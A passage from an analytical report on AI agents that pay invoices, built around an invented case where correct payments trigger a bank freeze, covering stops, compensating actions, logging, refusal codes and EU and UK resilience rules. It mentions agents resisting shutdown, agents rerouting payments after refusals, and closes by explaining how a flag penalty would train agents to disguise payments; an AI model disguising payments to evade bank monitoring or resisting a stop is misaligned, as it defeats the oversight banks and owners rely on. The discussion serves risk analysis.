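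Perez's four questions also help explain why the owner can do so little at 16:30. The owner has the authority to stop the agent but not to lift the freeze. The evidence behind the freeze is in the bank's monitoring system, where the owner cannot see it. The owner has the five delivery notes that could clear the payments, but the bank has not asked for them.

Perez devotes much attention to agents that resist being shut down, but this matters less here because the manufacturer's agent obeys immediately. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved such resistance. Several of the proposed reforms, such as a duty to maintain a working stop at each of the six places, would make stops more reliable, but even a perfectly reliable stop would not lift the freeze. The proposals for coping when a stop fails or comes too late are more relevant.

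### Compensating actions

When nobody can undo an action, a new action may offset it. A refund offsets a payment, and a correction offsets a mistaken email. The theory of such compensating actions comes from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a way to handle a long task by splitting it into smaller steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each step that might need reversing has a compensating step, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the task fails after step j, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

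T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel and then fails to book a car. The software cancels the hotel, then the flight.

Others can see the intermediate steps of a saga. If another customer finds the hotel full while the agent holds the last room, cancelling the booking later does not change what that customer saw or did next. Payment monitoring creates the same problem. The bank sees the five transfers at 16:05 and acts on them, and a later refund cannot remove them from its records.

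*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes by how far they can be reversed. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it. Compensable actions can be offset at a cost, as when an agent buys a ticket and then cancels it for a fee. Irreversible actions have no affordable remedy, and the paper's examples include a settled financial transaction.

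For each task, Zhai and colleagues also calculate a reversibility ratio ρ, the share of the agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent with tools to read invoices, check a balance, edit a draft and send an instant transfer would have ρ = 3/4. They infer that if the owner's wishes change, an average of at least (1 − ρ)n steps in a run of n carry an unavoidable cost, which would be 25 steps out of 100 for this agent. But the ratio counts tools, so this follows only if the agent uses them about equally often. An agent that reads nine documents before each transfer would make only ten transfers in 100 steps. The ratio also gives a €5 payment the same weight as a €500,000 one.

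Their broader and more useful conclusion is that a better model cannot reverse a settled payment, so the practical remedy is to change the tools or delay the irreversible step. If the agent had scheduled the five payments for Monday instead of sending them instantly, the owner could normally have cancelled them at 16:30. The bank might still have flagged the orders, and the supplier would have waited longer for its money.

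*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out a five-level scale from R0 to R4 and a strict test for exact restoration. The test requires that someone has a full record of the earlier state, that the person or agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The five payments pass only the first part, since the bank's records show the old balance of €310,000. They fail the second because the supplier would have to return the money, and the third because both the supplier and the bank have already seen the payments.

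The scale assumes that an action succeeds as requested, so it suits correct payments. But when a change incidentally notifies other people, Waghmare and Sufi classify it by whether someone can reverse the change itself, so the class can leave out what those people do with the information. A bank's flag is an effect of this kind, and it may harm the owner more than losing the €48,000, which the manufacturer owed anyway.

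A numerical approach comes from Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*. Their software looks for a way to reverse each proposed action and gives each step in the reversal a score φ between 0 and 1. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

φ(sequence) = min φ(step).

The tested version blocks actions that score below 0.80. A booking that the agent can cancel at a small loss might score 0.9 and pass. Actions with irreversible external effects score 0, so an instant payment would probably be blocked every time. An agent that pays suppliers could not do its job under this rule unless its owner approved each payment.

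### How researchers tested these systems

All four research teams tested their software on simulated tasks, recorded runs or small local setups.

| System | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility Classes (Waghmare and Sufi) | Replay of 2,158 recorded agent runs; experiments with local files, databases and browsers | The software would have stopped for approval in all 29 attack cases that could be tied to a specific action, against 18 for a simpler rule |
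| Revision Absorber (Zhai and colleagues) | 1,008 runs with a real model and simulated tools, on tasks such as planning an event | About the same quality as restarting the task, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps |
| RAC (Perera and colleagues) | Two sets of benchmark tasks with added disruptions | At least 1.5 to 8 times better on speed and model usage than recovery planned by a language model |
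| POLAR (Kang and colleagues) | Simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks with six models | Higher task scores in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type |

None of these tests appears to have included another institution that reacts to an action after it has succeeded. The researchers measured wasted steps, task scores, requests for approval, or whether a file returned to its earlier state. Kang and colleagues state that a task score does not directly measure prevented harm. Waghmare and Sufi say their evidence does not establish that harm is reduced in real use.

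Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks, and found that these works focus more on storing and retrieving that information than on controlling it or recovering from errors. The reviewers describe rollback, or returning to an earlier state, as the rarest capability.

In a local experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent create a database table, let someone else add a row, and then deleted the table to undo the agent's action. The database looked exactly as it had at the start, but the other person's row was gone. A refund can similarly restore an account's balance without reversing the payment's other effects on the account holder.

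### When a refund makes things worse

Suppose the supplier returns the €48,000 on Friday evening. If the frozen account still accepts incoming money, its balance rises from €262,000 to €310,000, the same as before the agent paid, but all of it is now frozen. The manufacturer again owes the supplier €48,000, a debt the agent's payment had settled, and cannot pay it from this account.

The refund can also attract suspicion. Launderers sometimes pay an honest business, cancel the order and ask for a refund, so that the money comes back from a respectable source. The supplier's bank would see a new customer's payments arrive and the same total leave within hours. If the supplier returned each payment separately, there would be ten transfers of €9,600 in one day instead of five. An analyst would need the emails about the refund to understand these transfers.

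The supplier may be unable to refund the payment if its bank has frozen the money or suspects that it comes from crime. An agent that promises a refund as its compensating action is relying on two banks it doesn't control.

Automatic compensation could trigger such refunds without anyone deciding to request them. When a tool fails, the software by Perera and colleagues retries if the problem seems temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally reverses the completed actions in its log. Suppose the manufacturer's agent worked this way, the owner had not stopped it, and a developer had registered "request a refund" as the compensating action for a payment. The bank's refusal at 18:00 could then lead the agent to try a second account and, if that failed, to ask the supplier to refund the five earlier payments, even though they were correct.

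If a tool has no registered compensating action, the software treats it as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption that may need more work, and it is always false for payments.

### Stops that leave work half done

Stopping an agent abruptly can create new problems. Perez cites machinery standards that distinguish an immediate cut in power from a controlled stop, in which the machine comes to rest before the power goes off. Payment tasks sometimes need a controlled stop too.

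In a variant of the example, the agent sends the five payments a minute apart, and the owner stops it after the second. The supplier has €19,200 and is still owed €28,800. If the contract requires full payment before delivery, the manufacturer has spent money and received nothing, so it is sometimes better to let the agent finish.

The order of the agent's steps also matters. Suppose the agent is set to pay an invoice and then record the payment in the company's accounts. If the owner stops it between these steps, the invoice still looks unpaid, and a bookkeeper may pay it again on Monday. The company would then have overpaid by €9,600 because the agent was stopped, even though the agent's payment was correct.

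An owner who cuts off everything may also lose the quickest way to answer the bank. The agent may have collected the purchase orders and delivery notes, and the analyst may need them on Friday evening. The owner could avoid this by withdrawing the agent's permission to pay but keeping its access to documents. None of the laws that Perez surveyed specifies the order in which to stop the parts of a system, so they give little help with such choices.

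### When stopping helps

A fair reply to all this is that a stop is meant to prevent further harm, and that it can still do. How much it prevents depends mainly on how many actions remain. Suppose an agent has N invoices to pay, sends r payments a minute, and the owner needs d minutes to notice a problem and stop it. As long as the agent has not already finished, the stop prevents

N − rd

payments. With 60 invoices and one payment a minute, a stop after 5 minutes prevents 55 payments, and a stop after 30 minutes prevents 30. If the agent sends everything in the first minute, as the manufacturer's agent did, the stop prevents none of them.

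Stopping the agent is most valuable when an outsider has hijacked it, since each payment prevented may save the full amount. For correct payments, the benefit is smaller and less certain, because the owner usually still owes the money and has to pay it some other way.

Stopping the agent also helps if it would react badly to a refusal, for example by trying a second account. In the earlier model of how freezes spread, an agent that often did this doubled the expected number of restricted accounts. Stopping it before the first refusal would avoid that increase. At 16:30 there is still time, because the sixth payment isn't due until 18:00.

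The provider of a popular agent faces the same choice on a larger scale. If 10,000 agents have just triggered the same monitoring rule, changing how they pay before the following Friday could prevent a second wave of flags, but the banks' analysts would still have the first wave to review. Stopping all 10,000 agents would leave their owners' other bills unpaid, including those due from accounts that no bank has restricted.

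## What records would have to show

In the invented example, the agent's log ends with five successful payments. The bank's case file starts with those payments and contains no explanation of why the manufacturer made them. Probably nobody has both records, and both are needed to find out why 40 people went without wages on Monday.

### What each side writes down

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe an agent's work as an execution path, a sequence of steps, each with an action type, an input and an output. Reading an invoice is one step, and calling the bank's payment interface is another. The paths they have seen range from a handful of steps to thousands. An agent's output can vary, so running it again would not reliably show why it made a payment. Its software therefore has to record the steps as they happen.

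A thorough log of this kind would include the five invoices and the bank's replies. It would have no entry for 16:05, because the bank sends no message when it flags a completed payment.

The bank keeps a payment record and usually a separate case file on the flag. The case file should show which rule or score produced the flag, and who or what froze the account. It won't include the invoices unless an analyst asked for them. The failed payroll appears elsewhere in the bank's systems as an ordinary refusal on a blocked account.

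The manufacturer and the bank can each easily get the cause wrong if they see only their own half of the records. The manufacturer might blame the agent for a freeze that a court ordered in an unrelated matter. The bank might conclude that the manufacturer was splitting up a large sum when it was paying for five deliveries.

What the bank did may also become harder to reconstruct. Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, which oversees US brokers, says in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that FINRA has found its member firms starting to explore AI agents that detect fraud or monitor money-laundering alerts. If such an agent froze the account at 16:20, the bank would need a log of that agent's steps too.

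### One payment, filled in

A joined record would start with the owner's instruction and continue past the bank's confirmation to the downstream effects. The table shows an invented example for the third of the five €9,600 payments. In this example, the owner's stop at 16:30 ended the agent's process but left the sixth payment in the queue, so it still went out at 18:00.

| Field | Entry | Who has it |
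|---|---|---|
| Instruction and authority | Standing mandate from the finance director: pay approved supplier invoices of up to €15,000 each | Manufacturer |
| Reason for paying | Invoice 1043, with its purchase order and delivery note | Manufacturer |
| Agent and model | Version of the agent's software, version of the language model, settings in use | Agent's provider |
| Tool call | Friday, 16:00:03: instant transfer of €9,600 to the supplier's account | Agent's software |
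| Payment reference | INV-1043, the same at both banks | Everyone who handled the payment |
| Status message | 16:00:07: supplier's account credited | Both banks, agent's software |
| First effect | 16:05: flag on all five payments, case 77120 | Bank only |
| Second effect | 16:20: freeze on the whole account by the bank's software, under the account contract, case 77120 | Bank; the owner knows of the freeze but not the case |
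| Human decision | 16:30: owner stops the agent | Manufacturer |
| Third effect | 18:00: sixth payment refused, account blocked | Bank, agent's software |
| Fourth effect | Monday, 09:00: payroll of €120,000 refused, account blocked | Bank, manufacturer |

The payment reference links the records in the first half of the table. In ISO 20022 messages, the payer's side can give each payment an end-to-end reference of up to 35 characters, which the banks pass on unchanged. Many systems add a longer, software-generated reference designed to be unique worldwide. If the agent's software puts the invoice number in the end-to-end reference, the owner, both banks and the supplier can find the same payment.

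An end-to-end reference identifies only one payment, however, while the freeze applies to the account. The sixth payment and the payroll have different references, so a search for INV-1043 would not find them. The bank's case number could connect them to the flag, but the owner doesn't know it. Joining the records therefore requires the payment reference, the case number, and someone with access to both.

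The record of a human decision needs more than a name and a time. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, lists what would count as evidence of human oversight: the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Kaptein and colleagues also doubt that an approval means much if the reviewer had to work through too much context under time pressure. The record should therefore show what the reviewer saw, such as whether an analyst who froze the account had read the delivery notes or had seen only five amounts and no invoices.

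*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, similarly criticizes ordinary logs. They typically record inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes a minimum record of the interaction between people and the system, which would improve the manufacturer's half of the record but would not supply the bank's.

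### What the refusal codes reveal

The agent's software first gets evidence of the freeze at 18:00, an hour and forty minutes after it happened, when the bank refuses the sixth payment. ISO 20022 has standard reason codes for refusals, and these four are the most relevant.

| Code | Meaning | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AC06 | The account is blocked | Who blocked it, on what legal basis, since when and for how long |
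| AC04 | The account is closed | Who closed it, and what happened to the balance |
| RR04 | Regulatory reason | Which rule applied, and to which party |
| MS03 | The bank has not specified a reason | Everything except the refusal |

AC06 is useful to an agent because it rules out a typing error or an empty account. Well-designed software would respond by contacting the owner instead of trying again. But a blocked supplier account can produce the same code as a blocked manufacturer account, so the software has to check which bank sent the refusal to tell whose account is blocked.

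RR04 can refer to a sanctions problem or to a more ordinary legal obstacle, so an owner who sees it can't conclude that the bank suspects a crime. In some countries, banks send MS03 instead of a more specific code because data protection rules restrict what they can reveal about an account holder.

Each of these codes is a reply to a single payment order, so none of them refers to the five earlier payments. ISO 20022 has no code for telling a customer that the bank has become suspicious of a payment it completed two hours earlier.

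### Events that follow and events that cause

Even with both halves, a joined record would be a list of events in order of time, and an agent that pays often makes such a list misleading. Suppose a bank freezes an account for a reason unrelated to any payment. If the account makes λ payments an hour at random times, the chance that at least one falls in the *t* hours before the freeze is

1 − e^(−λt).

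The chance that an account made a payment in the last hour is about 3 percent if it makes 20 payments a month, 24 percent if it makes 200, and 94 percent if it makes 2,000. So the owner of a busy agent will nearly always find a recent payment to blame.

A bank can directly test whether payments caused a flag by removing them from a copy of the account's history and running the monitoring rule again. Suppose the rule flags three or more payments of between €9,000 and €10,000 to a new payee within 24 hours, and the account made five. Removing the payment for invoice 1043, or any one of the others, leaves four, so the flag remains. Removing payments only one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them mattered. Removing all five makes the flag disappear, so the group caused it.

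Five payments can form 31 groups, which software can check instantly. Forty payments can form more than a trillion, so for a busy account the bank would have to start from the rule's conditions. If the bank used a statistical model, the result could also depend on the model's version, so the bank's half of the record needs a version number as much as the agent's half does.

The evidence for the other links varies in strength. If software froze the account because of the flag, its settings should show that. If an analyst did, nobody can rerun the decision, and the best evidence is what the analyst wrote at the time. The link from the freeze to the failed payroll is strong, because the refusal code shows a blocked account and the €262,000 balance would have covered the wages. Whether the missing wages then caused an employee to miss a rent payment depends on the employee's savings, which neither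 the bank nor the manufacturer records.

A joined record should include the evidence for each link, whether that is a matching case number, a repeated test or only the order of events.

### What existing duties require

Several existing rules and schemes cover parts of this record.

| Source | Whom it binds | What it covers | How long | Beyond the agent's own system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The system's ability to log events automatically | Sets no period | No |
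| AI Act, Article 19 | The same providers | Logs under their control | At least six months | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Logs under their control | At least six months | No |
| EU anti-money-laundering law | Banks and other covered firms | Customer documents and transactions; from July 2027 also assessments of suspicion | Five years after the customer relationship ends | Covers the bank's side, without the agent's reasons |
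| FINRA's 2026 statements on agents | Nobody; they are suggestions to US brokers | Prompts, outputs, model versions, agents' actions | Set no period | No |
| Signed payment mandates | Participants in the scheme | The user's instruction and the purchase | No general legal period | Yes, as far as the payment |

The AI Act's logging rules probably would not apply to the manufacturer's agent, because most payment agents are not high-risk systems, and the rules have not yet taken effect. They are still the closest thing to a general standard for agents' logs. Article 12 requires a system to record events that help identify risks, track the product after sale and monitor its operation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the law sets minimum log entries only for remote biometric identification systems, including the input that led to a match and the people who verified the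 result. A similar list would suit a bank's sanctions matches well, but no such requirement exists for payment agents.

The company that needs a log may not control it. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, limits the user's duty to keep logs to those "under their control". If the manufacturer rents its agent from a provider, the provider may hold the log, and a third company may run the language model. A private person whose agent buys groceries has no duty to keep logs, because the Act's definition of a user excludes personal, non-professional activity.

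Six months is also shorter than a freeze can last. Under UK law, the manufacturer's money could stay blocked until day 227 after the bank's report. A provider that deleted Friday's log after six months would lose the best explanation of the payments about six weeks before then. Article 26 instead requires financial institutions to keep the logs with their other regulatory documents.

Technical standards could fill in some details. Nannini and colleagues list two relevant European standards, one of them on logging in AI systems, but both were still drafts in April 2026. They also advise providers to fully inventory an agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An inventory for the manufacturer's agent would list the bank's payment interface. It would probably leave out the bank's monitoring system, since the agent has no connection to it, and the 40 employees,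 since the agent doesn't handle payroll.

Banks already have to keep their half of the records for much longer. Under the EU's 2015 directive, they must keep customer documents and transaction records for five years after the customer relationship ends. The regulation that applies from 10 July 2027 also requires them to keep their assessment of a suspicion, including the circumstances they considered, even if they decide not to report it. That will help with cases like the manufacturer's, because a bank that clears a customer on Friday evening will still have to record why. The law doesn't require the bank to find out whether an agent paid, or to tell the customer what it recorded.

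In the United States, FINRA discussed AI agents for the first time in its annual oversight report of 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's *GenAI* chapter warns that an agent's complicated chains of reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggests that brokers store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and consider how to track agents' actions. FINRA followed this with Ruppert's post, which states that it creates no new requirements. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) dates the post to 27 January 2026.

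Brokers still have to follow the older record-keeping rules, which generally require them to keep records for three or six years. In October, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, repeated that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI" (IT Brew, *How FINRA is using AI*). That leaves open which of an agent's thousands of steps count as records under those rules, a question that Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) still treat as difficult in the law-firm podcast *AI compliance*.

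### Signed mandates as evidence

A signed mandate comes closest to a record that several companies can check. The best-known mandates are those in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025. In its first version, a user who will not be present for the purchase signs an intent mandate with conditions such as the product and the maximum price. A user who is present signs a cart mandate for the exact items and total. A separate payment mandate can show the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

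The signature is cryptographic, so anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since. This makes it much better evidence that the account holder authorised the payment than a line in the agent's own log, which the provider could edit.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer had the right to commit the company. For example, an employee with access to the finance director's key could sign a technically valid mandate without having that right. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical authorisation from legal authority. Current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it the authority.

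A mandate would also do little to clear the five payments, since a launderer can sign one too. The first version of Google's protocol concentrated on card payments, so it offered little to a business that pays by bank transfer. The mandate records nothing after the payment, so it can't show what the bank did at 16:05.

### Why the two halves stay apart

The ban on tipping off prevents the bank from giving the owner a complete copy of its half. Even if the bank leaves out the report, other fields can reveal that it exists. A field marked "withheld" only in cases with a report would reveal it, and so could an access log showing that an investigator had opened the agent's file. The owner's version would have to look the same whether or not a report existed.

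Data protection law limits how much personal data anyone may collect and how long they may keep it. The joined record can name the finance director, the analyst and 40 employees. The employees' names aren't needed to explain the failed payroll, so the record could give only the payroll total and the number of people. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. FINRA warns that agents may accidentally store or disclose sensitive information, and a log that copies every prompt and invoice adds to that risk.

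Commercial secrecy is a further obstacle. The bank won't publish its monitoring rules, partly because criminals would use them. The supplier may not want its prices in a file that other companies can read, and the agent's provider may regard its prompts as trade secrets. Hashing can help with some of this. Software calculates a short fingerprint of the invoice, and the shared record stores only the fingerprint. If the manufacturer later shows the invoice to the bank, the bank can check that it is the same document. The fingerprint doesn't prove that the invoice's contents were true.

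### Who could join them

The least ambitious proposal is for the owner's side to prepare its half of the records in advance. Gong includes payment receipts, audit logs and "evidence envelopes" in the infrastructure that agents need, so that others can later establish who authorised a payment, under what mandate, who received it, and whether the service was delivered. The manufacturer could do this without anyone's permission and have the file ready for an analyst on Friday evening. But a dishonest business could produce an equally tidy file with forged delivery notes, so the bank would still have to check some of it independently. The file also wouldn't show the owner what caused the freeze.

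Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person and records the rules that applied when the agent acted. This would help a bank find out who is behind an agent, but it would not show why the bank became suspicious. The limits and open questions they list include participants outside the framework and the lack of empirical testing.

Banks in some countries have tried sharing information. In 2024, Singapore's central bank launched COSMIC, a platform that six large banks can use to share information about customers who show serious warning signs. In the Netherlands, five banks set up a joint company to search their business customers' payments together. They scaled it back in 2024 because the new EU regulation left less room for joint monitoring of ordinary customers. Both projects were meant to find more crime. They could help connect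 the manufacturer's bank with the supplier's, but the owner would still see nothing, and a mistaken suspicion could reach more banks.

Supervisor-only tracing would avoid some of these problems. Each party would keep its own half of the record under the shared payment reference, and only a supervisor or a court could join the halves. The supervisor could check whether a bank's rule had frozen many lawful accounts without telling any customer about a report. It would also need to join few records if it examined only flagged payments, which numbered about 5,080 out of a million in the earlier calculation.

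This arrangement would not help the manufacturer on Friday evening, because a supervisor's review takes far longer than a weekend. It would also require a legal power to demand logs from agents' providers, many of which are not financial firms and may be in another country. A permanent central database would attract thieves, so leaving the records where they are and joining them on request would be safer.

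A supervisor could begin by sampling, say, 500 freezes that banks later lifted, comparing the case files with the owners' records, and counting how many freezes followed an agent's correct payment. If 5 percent did, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Freezes that banks never lifted would need a separate study, since some of those customers may also have done nothing wrong.

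## What resilience rules and tests would have to cover

Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep important services running through a disruption and to restore them. EU and UK banks have legal duties to maintain it. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for computer systems that fail or come under attack. In the invented example, every system works and the bank acts lawfully, but 40 people still go without wages on Monday.

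### What DORA requires

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied since 17 January 2025. It binds 20 types of financial firm, including banks, payment institutions, crypto-asset service providers and insurers, with lighter duties for some small ones. It covers risks from information and communication technology (ICT), and its main duties fall into four groups:

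- **Risk management.** A bank's top management is responsible for ICT risk. The bank must map its systems and their links to one another, estimate what a severe disruption would do to its business, and test its continuity plans at least once a year.
- **Testing.** The bank must test the systems behind its critical functions every year. Firms that supervisors select must also let testers imitate real attackers against their live systems, normally every three years.
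- **Suppliers.** A bank that buys in ICT services remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties, and must keep a register of the contracts.
- **Incidents.** The bank must record every ICT incident, look for its root cause, and report major ones to its supervisor.

The map of systems might show that the bank's monitoring software can trigger a freeze. It would not show that the manufacturer's payroll depends on the frozen account, because the payroll isn't one of the bank's systems. DORA also requires firms to design network connections that can be cut instantly, to stop a problem from spreading. That makes sense during a cyberattack, but in the example, cutting off the account causes the harm.

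### Is a lawful freeze an incident?

DORA defines ICT incidents and payment incidents separately. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a third definition in March 2026 in *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting*, which applies from 18 March 2027.

| Definition | What must have happened | Does the freeze at 16:20 fit? |
|---|---|---|
| ICT-related incident (DORA) | An unplanned event compromises the security of network and information systems and harms data or services | No, because no system failed and nobody broke into one |
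| Payment-related incident (DORA) | An unplanned event, whether or not it involves ICT, harms payment data or payment services | Probably not, because the bank imposed the freeze deliberately |
| Operational incident (UK) | An event disrupts the firm's operations, and through them a service to an outside user or that user's data | Probably not, because the bank's operations ran normally |

The definition of a payment incident comes closest. It does not require a security problem, and the manufacturer has clearly lost a payment service. But the event must be "unplanned". The manufacturer could argue that nobody planned to stop an honest company's wages. The bank could answer that it planned the monitoring rule and the freeze, and was only wrong about the customer. The bank's reading seems more natural, since otherwise every mistaken decision by an analyst would be an incident.

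The answer could change if many accounts were involved. If a faulty update made a rule freeze 10,000 lawful accounts, the freezes would be unplanned on any reading. They would be harder to classify if the rule worked as written and 10,000 similar agents happened to match it.

The UK definition omits the word "unplanned", which some firms asked the FCA to add. It excludes a temporary, controlled interruption such as a routine update, unless the interruption goes wrong. It also treats an event with cascading effects as one series of linked events, so a bank would have to consider the later effects too. But the series must begin with something that disrupts the bank's own operations.

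### What counts as major

Under DORA, firms have to report only major incidents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds. An incident is major if it affects a critical service, which includes any financial service that needs authorisation, and meets at least two of the thresholds below. A successful break-in that could lead to data losses needs no second threshold.

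| Threshold, in simplified form | The manufacturer's freeze |
|---|---|
| More than 10 percent of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients | No, one client |
| More than 10 percent of the service's average daily transactions, by number or value | No |
| Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, or similar damage to the bank's reputation | Not so far |
| Longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in an ICT service behind a critical function | Yes, 64 hours and 40 minutes by the time the payroll is due |
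| Impact in two or more member states | No |
| Harm to data that affects the bank's business or its legal compliance | No |
| More than €100,000 in costs and losses for the bank | No, because the manufacturer's own losses do not count |

The 40 employees probably don't count as affected clients either, because the regulation includes third parties only if the contract between the bank and its client explicitly covers them as beneficiaries.

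A freeze that lasted two days and appeared in a newspaper would meet two of these thresholds, so the definition of an incident excludes more freezes than the thresholds do. Smaller incidents also count together if they share an apparent root cause, occur at least twice within six months and jointly meet the conditions. A badly written monitoring rule could cause enough mistaken freezes over several weeks to meet them, if a supervisor accepted that such freezes were incidents.

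A bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours and a final one within another month. It must also tell clients without undue delay if the incident affects their financial interests. After a mass freeze, the bank would have to describe the fault to everyone without revealing which customers it had reported to the authorities.

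The ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, gives the first yearly count. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, more than 60 percent of them in banking. They included an outage of the euro area's large-payment system in February and the power cut in Spain and Portugal in April. About two-thirds caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions. That is reassuring about system failures, but the count includes only what firms classified as incidents, so it provides no evidence about mistaken freezes.

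### Starting from the harm

UK banks must also follow resilience rules the FCA introduced in 2021. Each bank identifies its important business services, meaning those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm, and sets an impact tolerance for each. The tolerance is the most disruption the bank will accept, usually given as a length of time. The bank must then show that it can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible disruption, whatever the cause.

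Suppose the manufacturer's bank has set a tolerance of 24 hours for disruption to outgoing business payments. The account freeze stops the manufacturer from making these payments for more than 64 hours, but the bank has not breached its tolerance, because the tolerance applies to the service as a whole, which still works for all its other customers.

When a bank freezes an account, it should still ask how long the customer can go without making payments. For an employer, that may be until payday. A bank could set an internal limit on this basis, such as requiring a person to review every automatic freeze within four hours. In the example, the review would be due by 20:20 on Friday, which leaves the weekend to sort things out. The bank would have to pay analysts to work evenings and weekends, and a review might confirm the suspicion.

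Under the new UK reporting rules, a firm must report an incident that it reasonably believes poses a risk of "intolerable levels of harm" to consumers, or a risk to firms' soundness or the market. The FCA refused to define this with numbers because firms differ too much in size and type. Some firms that responded to the consultation worried about having to assess harm further downstream, such as to their clients' clients. The manufacturer's employees are two steps away from the bank, much like those clients' clients.

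Neither regime covers the manufacturer, because it is not a financial firm. The agent's provider might be covered if it held a payment licence, and DORA can apply to an ICT supplier that serves banks. But a software company that rents an invoice agent to a factory generally has no duty under either regime to plan for a frozen account. Most of the following measures would therefore be voluntary.

### Before the agent pays

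| Measure | Effect in the example | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of dependent payments | Shows that a payroll is due on Monday | Someone must keep it current | Leaves out whatever nobody listed |
| Limits on speed and total | A cap of €20,000 a day for a new payee lets €19,200 leave on Friday | The supplier waits for €28,800 | A freeze still blocks the whole balance |
| Staged payments to new payees | The agent pays one invoice, then waits for the supplier to confirm receipt | Later payment, perhaps a lost discount | One payment can be enough to cause a freeze |
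| Advance notice to the bank | An analyst may already have the delivery notes at 16:05 | Staff time, and disclosure of business information | Launderers can give notice too, and software may freeze the account anyway |
| Human approval | The finance director may postpone the payments | Delay and the director's time | The director would probably approve five genuine invoices |

The map is probably the most useful of these because it deals directly with the missed wages. It would list each payment due from the account, the amount, who depends on it and how long it can wait. If the supplier's invoices are not due for another week, the agent could pay them on Monday afternoon, after the payroll has gone out. The bank would see the same five payments and might still freeze the account, but it would freeze €142,000 instead of €262,000, and the staff would have been paid.

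Payment caps help more against errors and hijacked agents than against freezes triggered by correct payments, since a single payment of €9,600 can get the whole account frozen.

Staging means paying whole invoices on different days. It should not involve splitting an invoice or keeping payments below a threshold the owner believes the bank monitors, because the bank could reasonably see either as an attempt to hide something.

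Human approval has to be selective. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, describes relying on a person to check all of an agent's actions as "unlikely to be realistic". If checking a payment takes five minutes, checking all 200 payments an agent makes in a month would take almost 17 hours. Checking only the ten that go to new payees would take 50 minutes. The person should see the map of dependent payments as well as the invoices, because the invoices alone would not show why a payment should wait.

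### After a refusal

| Measure | Effect in the example | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic rerouting | The second company account stays out of the case | Bills also wait after an ordinary technical failure | Someone must be reachable on Friday evening |
| Reserve account at another bank | €120,000 held there can pay the wages on Monday | About €3,600 a year, if the money could earn 3 percentage points more elsewhere | The other bank may freeze it too |
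| Named contact at the bank | The delivery notes reach an analyst on Friday evening | The bank must staff the role and may charge for it | The contact may be unable to explain or lift the freeze |
| Payroll fallback | A lender or payroll company pays the staff | About €360 in interest on €120,000 for 11 days at 10 percent a year | The lender may refuse unless a contract commits it in advance |

A ban on rerouting by agents is compatible with a reserve account controlled by the owner. An agent that switches accounts seconds after a refusal has no information about why the payment was refused. An owner who has set money aside beforehand can personally decide to use it for wages and tell the first bank. The owner also has to check that this is allowed, because a court order or sanctions may cover everything the company owns, in which case paying from the reserve would be illegal.

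If a missed payroll would cost the manufacturer €50,000 in penalties, emergency loans and lost staff, a reserve costing €3,600 a year is worth it only if the yearly chance of missing payroll is above about 7 percent. Freezes after correct payments are probably much rarer than that for most companies. A committed credit line is likely to be cheaper, though the lender may charge for keeping it open. Either would also help if the bank's systems failed, so freezes need not justify the whole expense.

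These later measures have an advantage over the earlier ones, because they don't require anyone to predict which payments will look suspicious.

### Why an agent should not learn to avoid flags

A developer might try to solve the whole problem by training the agent to cause fewer flags. In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions and repeats those that earn a higher score. The developer could set the score to

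score = V − cF,

where V is the value of the completed tasks, F is the number of flags and c is the penalty for each flag.

An agent can raise this score honestly, for example by giving every payment a complete reference, or by disguising payments as something else. The formula rewards both equally because F counts only flags, not the reasons for their absence. Training would therefore make disguised payments more common, even if the agent had no intention to deceive.

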